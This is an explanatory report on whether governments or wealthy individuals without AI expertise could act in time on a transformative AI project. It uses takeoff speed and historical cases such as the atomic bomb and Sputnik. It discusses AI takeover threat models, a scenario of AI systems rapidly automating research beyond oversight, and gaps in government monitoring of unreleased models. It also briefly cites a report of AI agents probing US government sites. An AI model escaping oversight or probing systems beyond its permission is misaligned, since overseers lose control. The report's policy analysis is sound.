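# How quickly a government or leader without AI expertise could act on a transformative AI project, and what takeoff speed changes

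## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, but in less time. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Most of the people with the authority to stop those companies, or the money to buy into them, could not follow a technical paper on AI. If one of them, such as a president or a billionaire, heard that a company may be close, they would have to find out whether it was true, choose a response and carry it out. Whether they could do this in time depends on how long they take to act and how soon the technology reaches a point where outside action can no longer change the result.

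The question goes back to 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, asked on the web forum LessWrong whether the world's elites would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered "probably not". Some of the opinions he collected there concerned timing. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble that would probably come too late, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that governments would see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead. MIRI also asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable events, and published first results that September in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) A year later, in chapter 5 of the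 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and whether large powers would monitor it or take control of it first. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Computers adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts text well, and then adjust them further until it does well on tasks that human or automated graders score. Building a frontier model takes chips, data, specialists and money. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a digest from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Data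 centres hold large numbers of these chips, and the computing power they provide is called compute. The data are text, code and images, some of which other models now generate.

A leading company has a few hundred to a few thousand of these specialists. Its total headcount overstates the number because many employees sell the product. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI.

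Before the training run that produces a finished model, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models that are never released. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. A newcomer might spend less, because it can skip experiments whose results are already clear from the leaders' work. The evidence for this is thin. The Chinese company MiniMax put about 23% of its research compute spending into final runs, which fits the idea, but Z.ai, also Chinese, put in about 12%, close to OpenAI's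 share.

At the end of 2025, five developers, all parts of American companies, had most of the compute at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, of 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are rough (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and already old. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

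OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so a government that wanted to cut either company off could go to those suppliers. Competitors are also close behind the leading companies. On Epoch AI's measure of hacking and other cyber skills, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If other skills spread at a similar pace, stopping only the leading company would gain a government roughly half a year.

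### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People usually expect a takeoff because they think AI systems will do more and more of the work of building their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share prospectus of Anthropic, a leading AI company, as making this feedback loop the core of its business plan.

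In this report, a fast takeoff lasts days to months, a slow one lasts several years or more, and one that lasts a year or two falls in between. Other writers use different cutoffs, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. Many people now use "slow" for a takeoff that would be moderate on his scale.

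Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic output rather than machine ability. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate the world economy has ever sustained. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would feel like an upheaval to a finance minister, so a leader who hears "slow" from an adviser could easily expect something much gentler.

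The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether progress would be concentrated in one AI system or spread across many projects, rather than about its pace. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow everyone's ability to control it, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together, though quickly enough that the economy might double in months. If Hanson is right, an outsider could not stop the advance by shutting down any one project.

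In the sort of world Yudkowsky describes, the winner would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Takeoff speed matters here because if takeoff takes less time than the leading project's head start, that project could finish before any other begins its own takeoff. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, as Grace summarises them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

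In a reply that Grace printed alongside the summary, Christiano doubted that this would happen. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since 2014. With a budget of $50 billion a year, and ignoring growth in the world economy, the same arithmetic gives a 200-fold jump, which is still enormous but much more plausible.

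### Who the outsiders are and what they can do

An outsider is a state or powerful individual with no AI expertise of its own and no part in the leading project. Outsiders differ greatly in the resources and influence they can use.

A state can use law and force, but its options depend on where the project is. The government of the country hosting the project can issue orders to the company, its staff and its data centre operators, while a foreign government has to bargain, withhold supplies or resort to sabotage. A head of government can start any of these actions, but has very little time and sees mostly what advisers choose to present. A rich individual cannot forbid anyone to do anything, but can commit money within a day and can probably get a company's chief executive on the phone.

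A fortune of $100 billion would buy only about a tenth of either Anthropic or OpenAI, which Ruwitch (2026) reported were valued at $965 billion and $852 billion.

What an outsider might do falls under three headings, and they need very different amounts of time.

*Restricting or stopping a project* means making the company slow down, limit what it releases or shut down. A government could do this by legal order, by cutting off chips or electricity, or in an extreme case by force. These measures leave the knowledge, the staff and the competitors in place. The government needs to know what to forbid and how to check that the company obeys, but it does not need to know how to build a model.

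*Taking over a project* means gaining command of it by purchase, contract or nationalisation. Grace notes Bostrom's distinction between the people who work on a project and the people who control it. A takeover aims to replace the controllers while keeping the workers. Buying shares may not be enough to replace the controllers. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that belongs to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the directors, so someone who bought every share on the open market would still not control the company. A state could override such arrangements by law, but it could not so easily make the researchers stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that top researchers care not only about pay but also about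 access to compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom in how they work.

*Building a rival* means assembling the chips, data and people for a new project that can match the leader. Well-known founders have tried, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) observed that they need enormous sums even if their ideas are good. Experienced researchers are scarcer than money. The forecasting company FutureSearch counted roughly 320 employees at one challenger, Reflection AI, but could identify only a few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among them. It also noted that contracts barring staff from joining a competitor for six to twelve months slow hiring at such firms. A rival also has to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing, which a ban does not require.

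### The response-time test

The outsider's response time runs from the first available sign of the project to an action that takes effect. The window runs from that same first sign to the moment when outside action can no longer change the outcome. The outsider is in time only if

*time to notice + time to judge + time to decide + time to take effect < window.*

Noticing ends when the sign has the outsider's attention. Judging ends when the outsider understands well enough, probably through advisers, what the project can do and how soon. Deciding ends when the outsider commits to a particular action, after any lawyers, ministers, allies or business partners involved have given their views. The last stage is the time between the order and its result, such as the months between signing a law and the first inspection under it. An action passes the test if it arrives before the matter is closed,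 whether or not it is wise.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, argues that events would move much faster than human institutions were built to handle. This is the general reason to fear that the sum will be too large. Takeoff speed determines how much faster events would move. The window usually opens before takeoff, while AI is still below human level, and it can close before takeoff is over, for instance once a project has a decisive strategic advantage.

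Suppose a project gives its first outward sign ten months before its AI reaches human level. Takeoff then lasts two months, and the chance to intervene disappears when takeoff ends, so the window is twelve months. These numbers are invented, as are all the figures in the table, which are in months.

| Action | Notice | Judge | Decide | Take effect | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or stop | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
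| Take over | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Build a rival | 3 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 30 |

Only the restriction arrives in time. The takeover is about a month too late, but would succeed if the outsider noticed the project after one month instead of three. The rival would come far too late. If takeoff lasts 26 months instead of two and nothing else changes, the window grows to 36 months and all three actions fit inside it. If takeoff lasts two months but the first sign appears only on the day the AI reaches human level, the window closes before the outsider has noticed anything.

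In real cases the stages overlap, and a government that has already passed the necessary law or hired the necessary experts needs months less to act once the first sign appears. Nobody knows the window's length while it is open, so a leader who waits for certainty may run out of time, and one who acts without judging the evidence first may shut down the wrong project. An early action can also change the window's length. In the invented case, a restriction that takes effect in month eight and delays the project by three months moves the deadline from month twelve to month fifteen, so the takeover that would have come too late now succeeds.

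## How long governments took to act on the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is probably the best-documented case of leaders without scientific training acting on a technology that could change the balance of power. Archives date almost every step, so this section uses real intervals in place of the invented ones above. American physicists learned of the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the army exploded the first bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. More than half of that time passed before the government firmly decided to build the bomb.

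### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or, if fast enough, cause an explosion. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reported the discovery to a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, according to the official American history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

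The news took another eight and a half months to reach President Franklin Roosevelt. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist who feared that Germany would build a bomb first, helped Albert Einstein write the President a letter, dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, agreed to take it to him. War then broke out in Europe, and Sachs did not deliver the letter until 11 October, according to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011). Roosevelt worried about the money that day but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. He wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), dated 19 October, that he had convened a board to investigate. The board, called the Uranium Committee, first met two days later.

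Very little happened after that quick start. The committee's first recommendation led to $6,000 of spending in February 1940. University laboratories did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, largely with money from private foundations. In June 1940 Roosevelt put Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, in charge of a new body for war research, which absorbed the committee. Bush later asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, but its first two reviews gave him no grounds for spending heavily. The first panel wrote in May 1941 that a bomb could not come before 1945, and the second could promise no immediate applications in its July review.

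A British report changed Bush's mind that same month, and on 9 October 1941 he took its findings to Roosevelt. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* explains that Roosevelt told him not to go beyond research and development, although the meeting is often described as the decision to build the bomb. Roosevelt approved production in stages. On 19 January 1942 he returned a favourable report with a handwritten "OK". On 17 June he approved pilot plants and gave the army the job of building them. In September the army put Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved detailed plans for full production. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

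Under the response-time test, noticing took about 8.5 months (from Bohr's talk to Sachs's visit), judging 24 (to Bush's briefing), deciding 14.5 (to the approval of the production plans) and taking effect 30.5. The boundaries are debatable. If the firm decision is dated to June 1942, 41 months came before it and 37 after, instead of 47 and 31. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the major commitment from Groves's appointment and finds that the government spent more than 100 times as much in the three years after it as in the three years before, when it spent $15 million in total.

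Once the decision to build the bomb was firm, spending sped up the work. In November 1942 the project's leaders chose to skip pilot plants for their main production methods and go straight to industrial scale. They pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. By June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and roughly two thirds of its spending went on construction.

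Roosevelt caused little of the delay. He approved Bush's research body in under ten minutes, and in March 1942 he answered a progress report within two days. His slowest known reply took seven and a half weeks, a period that included the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Bush went ahead in the meantime. Most of the delay came from the officials and reviewers between the President and the physicists.

Even a better committee would have needed some of the 24 months spent on evaluation, because some of the physics was not yet known. Experimenters did not show which form of uranium splits most readily until March 1940, and plutonium, used in the first bomb tested, was unknown until February 1941. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that spending even 40% of national income would probably not have produced a bomb between 1932 and 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend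 it on. But two physicists in Britain had done the crucial calculation by early 1940, about twenty months before Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, so a year or more of the delay was probably avoidable.

### What the MAUD report added

Einstein had told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that the government secure uranium ore, appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help to fund their research (Library of Congress, 2020). A president could take these steps without deciding anything about a weapon, and Roosevelt more or less took them.

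In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. This isotope splits most readily but makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. They concluded that a pound or two of it, nearly pure, might be enough if fast neutrons carried the reaction. A French estimate published the year before was 44 tons. The British government set up a group of physicists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to check Frisch and Peierls's calculation.

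The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and be light enough for an existing bomber to carry. It estimated that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. On the advice of industrial engineers, it expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The members said they had started with "more skepticism than belief", and they warned that any considerable delay in deciding would delay the weapon by the same amount.

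Bush therefore had a design, a price, a date and a reason not to wait. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the original report's influence to these concrete plans and to the standing of the scientists, whom Bush and Roosevelt both trusted. Bush also had an American panel check the physics. In November the panel confirmed the report's main conclusion but was less optimistic.

Several of the British estimates were badly wrong. Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times the British estimate, and that the estimated operating cost per bomb was about 70 times too low. The predicted date was a year and a half too early. The American reviewers who had written "not before 1945" were right about the date but had not persuaded Bush. This suggests that a leader who cannot check the physics responds more readily to a costed plan from credible people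 than to an accurate but vague forecast. It is only one case, though, and by the autumn of 1941 Bush also expected the United States to enter the war.

The British findings were also held up in the United States. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew there in August 1941 to find out why nobody had responded. According to the Nuclear Museum, he learned that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, had put the British papers in his safe without showing them to the members. Oliphant went to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two argued for action. Ord gives them much of the credit for the American commitment. But according to Gosling, Bush already had a draft of the report in July, so Oliphant may only have sped up the decision.

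### Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union

German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards, more than five months before Sachs saw Roosevelt. The early start achieved little because the project never received the commitment an industrial effort needed. German physicists also mismeasured graphite, one of two materials that could slow neutrons in a reactor. They therefore depended on the other, heavy water, which came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

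By mid-1942 the German effort had stalled at the laboratory stage. The US government did not learn this until a mission followed the Allied armies into Europe in 1944, so for about two years the American project was racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Roosevelt's advisers were right about the technology but overestimated Germany's progress. A leader who hears that a foreign AI project is close to succeeding could make the same mistake.

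Britain assessed the science most accurately but could not spare the resources to build a bomb while it was fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to work on the American project. It decided to make its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952.

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a leadership that had the information and did not act on it. In September 1941 a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The New York Review of Books recounts that the young physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Joseph Stalin the following April to urge a Soviet programme, after he noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals and correctly inferred a secret project.

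Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume on 28 September 1942 and founded a laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in April 1943. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that the laboratory still had only 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. By then Soviet spies were supplying thousands of pages on the British and American work. One reason the effort stayed small was distrust of this intelligence. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book, cites an intelligence officer who recalled that Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick to draw the country into huge and useless spending. The German invasion also left little to spend. The effects of the two are hard to separate, and Stalin might have waited even if he had believed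 the intelligence.

Stalin hesitated until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that gave a special committee under Beria its own budget and staff, and barred other bodies from interfering. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung). The work took four years even with top priority, very large numbers of prison labourers, and stolen designs that probably saved a year or two.

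This late response still came in time to break the American monopoly. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, too few to threaten the Soviet Union seriously. The American lead fell far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival had years to build its own bomb.

### Truman's fifteen weeks

Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project until it was almost finished. In June 1943, as a senator investigating waste in defence spending, he asked about land purchases in Washington State, where the army was preparing to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* notes that even as vice-president he did not know the project existed. He became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945.

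Stimson mentioned the subject soon afterwards but did not press it. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), written on 24 April, he explained that he had held back because of the pressure on the new president, and asked for a meeting as soon as possible. They met the next day. Groves brought a 23-page report on the science, the factories, foreign programmes and the plans for using the weapon, and Stimson brought three pages on its political consequences. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, estimates that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in that time. Groves later recalled that Truman complained, "I don't like to read papers," and kept interrupting.

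The bombing of Hiroshima followed 103 days later. Accounts differ on how much Truman understood by then. According to the Department of Energy, he approved the order listing the target cities. In an interview, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), Wellerstein says he has found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order. He argues that Truman learned only after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city rather than a military base, and had no warning of the second bomb. He bases this partly on a journal entry in which Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". If Wellerstein is right, a president with full legal authority and three months' notice still did not control what the project did, because its plans went ahead without him.

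On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing. Groves had reported that another bomb could be ready within about a week. The order took effect at once because everyone who had to obey it was in Truman's chain of command.

### Sputnik and the effect of a public shock

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957, and radio amateurs around the world could hear its signal. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers already knew this could happen. A 1955 paper for his National Security Council had warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige. The army's rocket engineers had offered to launch one, but the Pentagon had preferred a navy project.

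Public alarm changed the decision within weeks. On 8 November the Defense Department told the army to prepare a launch, and the army put Explorer 1 into orbit 84 days later, on 31 January 1958. The Defense Department founded ARPA, an agency for advanced military research, on 7 February. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October.

These responses were fast partly because the army already had a suitable rocket and NASA opened with about 8,000 employees from an older aeronautics agency. The shock sped up decisions far more than it sped up the building of new capabilities, which still took years. No American orbited the Earth until February 1962.

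The table shows months from the first sign to a firm decision, and from the decision to its result. The first sign is a scientific discovery in some cases and evidence of a rival's work in others, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Case | First sign | Firm decision | Result | Months to decide | Months to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, bomb | Fission reported, January 1939 | Production plans approved, December 1942 | First test, July 1945 | 47 | 31 |
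| Germany, bomb | Fission reported, January 1939 | None | None | – | – |
| Britain, bomb | Fission reported, January 1939 | Own bomb approved, January 1947 | First test, October 1952 | 95 | 69 |
| Soviet Union, bomb | Spy's report, September 1941 | Top priority, August 1945 | First test, August 1949 | 47 | 48 |
| Truman, halt to bombing | Land inquiry, June 1943 | Order to stop, August 1945 | No third attack | 26 | Under 1 |
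| United States, satellite | Sputnik, October 1957 | Army told to prepare, November 1957 | Explorer 1, January 1958 | 1 | 3 |
| United States, ARPA | Sputnik, October 1957 | Founding directive, February 1958 | Agency exists, February 1958 | 4 | Under 1 |
| United States, NASA | Sputnik, October 1957 | Law signed, July 1958 | Agency opens, October 1958 | 10 | 2 |

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

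Some people now call for a Manhattan Project for AI, but the state's position is different this time because companies have already made the commitment that took Roosevelt nearly four years. Levin and Maas estimated in 2020 that a project as large as the original, relative to the American economy, would cost about $80 billion a year, and they thought private companies could not take it on. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, already well over half of that.

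Private companies have already built the data centres and models, so a government that wants to restrict or take over a project can skip the long construction stage. A government that wants its own project still has to go through it. But private funding also means that AI work would continue through two years of official hesitation, because the companies have paying users and investors. The American bomb project moved slowly while Roosevelt paid little, because Washington was its only customer.

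An outsider should notice an AI project sooner. Groves could hide whole towns from a senator, but large data centres are hard to conceal. Companies also publish some of their research and sell their models to the public, so a head of government can try a model in an afternoon. But Ord points out that foreign programmes overlooked open papers they needed on reactor materials and on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. A data centre's size also indicates only how much compute a company has, not what its unreleased models can do.

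A government could well take longer to decide what to do about an AI project than Roosevelt and Truman took over the atomic bomb in the 1940s. They gave orders in wartime about a secret military programme. A president who shut down an AI company in peacetime would cut off businesses that rely on its models and would face legal challenges from its shareholders.

Such an order might also achieve less. A bomb needed uranium, and by 1945 the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Advanced chips are scarce too, but thousands of ordinary firms use them, so a general ban would be costly. Someone can also copy a finished model's weights to another country, while each new bomb needed its own supply of uranium or plutonium.

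AI may also never produce an event as clear as Hiroshima or Sputnik. Stalin and Eisenhower both had years of warnings but acted within weeks of an event that nobody could dispute. AI advances through a stream of releases, test results and company announcements, and a sceptical adviser can explain away any one of them, much as Beria dismissed his spies' reports.

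## Whether an outsider would notice in time

Stalin received years of reports about the atomic bomb and did little with them, while Truman, as a senator and then as vice-president, received none. An outsider could likewise miss an AI project for lack of any sign of it, or because nobody in authority takes the signs seriously.

### Finding the projects

In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Carrigan quotes in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was near. He predicted that they would probably start once prestigious scientists commonly saw a substantial chance of its arriving soon. A government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

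In Bostrom's view, the difficulty of monitoring depends on its purpose. An agency can track the leading project by concentrating on the few best-funded ones, but to prevent all unauthorised work it has to watch far more people because, he wrote, AI research requires only a personal computer. The agency could still list most of the capable researchers with a long-standing interest in AGI, though Grace notes in her summary that a small project kept secret from the start might be hard to trace. Officials might also miss what was happening if firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

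Bostrom's condition about scientists has been met. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. It cites warnings from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's highest prize, and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had testified to a Senate committee.

Frontier AI work can no longer be done on a personal computer. The five American developers with most of the frontier compute are well known, and a foreign ministry could identify the companies to watch by reading newspapers. Small groups still matter if a government wants to stop all AI work, because anyone can download open-weight models that trail the best by about half a year, but they matter much less if it only wants to know who is ahead.

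From outside, though, a data centre training a much better model looks like one running existing models for customers, so an agency can know which companies to watch without knowing how advanced their models are.

### Whether leaders would recognise the signs

Muehlhauser's original post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), made a hopeful argument, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument was that AI would probably give visible signs before it reached human level, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly and new insights often need years of adjustment. Leaders who saw the signs would probably take safety measures, as they had against asteroids, which would also be in their own interest. The measures would work, partly because leaders can find good advice with simple rules,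 such as looking for Nobel prize winners, and partly because early AI systems could help solve safety problems.

Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs above 10%. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient. Someone with moderate doubts like these could conclude "probably not" without thinking any single step unlikely. For example, if there is a 90% chance that signs appear, a 60% chance that leaders act on them and a 60% chance that their measures suffice, the chance that all three happen is about 32%. Only the 90% figure has any basis in his post, where it is an upper limit.

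Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* includes a more optimistic view from Jonah Sinick, who replied in effect that leaders would do better than this. He argued that an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, so even a leader with no interest in the distant future would want to prevent it, and that information about the danger was becoming easier to find.

Since 2013, AI systems have beaten people at Go, passed versions of the Turing test, made art and driven cars. People had proposed each of these as proof that AGI was close, but *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that few saw them that way once they happened.

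Yudkowsky had explained why this might happen in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects many signs that artificial general intelligence is close, but none that will work like a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute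 each one.

Yudkowsky does not think experts can raise the alarm either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent system had scored 50 to 60%. Within about six weeks, other researchers could have submitted a paper reporting up to 70%.

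Surveys are little better. One asked 352 researchers when AI would have an even chance of being able to replace people. The answer was 121 years when the question was about "all occupations" but 44 years when it was about "every task". If a president asks an expert panel for a date, the answer may therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups often begin to act on a disputed danger without any single alarm. Evidence, public statements and changing norms gradually make it respectable to worry, and people who look only for an alarm may neglect these smaller steps. Something like this has happened with AI, though it took years. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.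 This gradual process could be quick enough for a slow takeoff, but it is probably much too slow for one that lasts two months.

### Recognising when AGI is one state project away

Levin and Maas looked for signs that specialists could agree on in advance. They call the last stretch of AGI research a "runway". By then the main theoretical problems are solved, and a state that spent enough could finish within several years what would otherwise take a decade or more. They propose six kinds of evidence that the field has reached it:

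- researchers have broken the problem into parts that, once solved, would add up to AGI;
- they know how performance grows with compute, data and training time;
- progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare insights;
- teams can try several approaches at the same time;
- experiments give results quickly;
- companies or governments change their behaviour, for instance by suddenly seeking far more money.

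An outsider without expertise can directly observe only the change in how companies and investors behave, which has been large. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion, so Levin and Maas reasoned that someone would have paid if the case for AGI had been convincing. OpenAI alone has now committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. They also suggested, very roughly, that a state sprint would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Measured against OpenAI's compute budget, that would now be $500 billion to $5 trillion a year. By their reasoning, investors now behave as if the field has reached the runway, and companies have begun spending accordingly without waiting for a state.

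Investors and governments can both be wrong about whether AGI is near. DARPA, the American military research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on an attempt at general AI that turned out to be premature. Levin and Maas also allow that AGI could arrive without a surge in spending beforehand, if one last discovery lets existing hardware do far more than before.

They also warn that recognition could come suddenly. A government that decides it could sprint to AGI will assume that its rivals can do the same, and may start at once even if it is unsure about the science. An outsider would then notice sooner, but more projects would also start.

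### What the US government could detect

Wasil and colleagues examined a scenario in which the danger develops inside a single company. Its current model makes AI research two to three times as fast, and the next one makes it about ten times as fast. Under pressure from competitors, the company lets the new model automate much of its research. Within a few days to a few months, the AI far surpasses the best human scientists. They argue that the best time to step in is before this acceleration begins, so most of the problem is detecting the danger by then.

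The paper describes several ways officials might find out. They could interview researchers at the top three to five developers every month, since researchers are often the first to see a new ability. Government institutes could test the models. Companies could file compulsory reports, employees could contact officials directly, and analysts could follow public information about AI, including large hardware purchases.

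In 2024, the American and British governments had no reliable way to notice a worrying new ability in an AI model. Companies decided whether to give the two countries' testing institutes access to their strongest internal models. An executive order by President Joe Biden required developers of powerful models to share the results of any safety tests they ran, but not to run them. A company that noticed a worrying ability halfway through training, outside a formal test, did not have to tell anyone.

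A warning could reach the government without reaching anyone who would act on it. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see the problem. A minister can easily understand why a model that helps make a pathogen is dangerous. It is much less obvious that a model's skill at AI research is a matter of national security, though in this scenario that warning is more urgent. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, and an office that would alert the president.

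President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the federal reporting requirement. The American testing institute has become CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. California and New York passed reporting laws later that year, and California's also protects employees who report serious dangers. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Companies have also begun to publish more about their own failures. Condon reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models.

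### The gap between internal and released models

Customers would never have used the model in that scenario, and unreleased models are the main thing outsiders cannot see in 2026. Companies train, test and use stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A leader who tries the best public chatbot, or pays an adviser to test it, learns roughly what the company could do some months earlier.

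The harm from this delay depends on takeoff speed. Suppose companies release each model four months after they start using it themselves. If takeoff lasts 26 months, an outsider sees each stage four months late but still has plenty of time to act. A two-month takeoff would end before the first model it produced was released.

The gap between a developer's best internal model and its public ones could also grow when it matters most. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer for research than as a product, and chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. A company might also withhold a very capable model because it is dangerous, which would protect the public from misuse but leave outsiders with an even more outdated picture of what AI can do.

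### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

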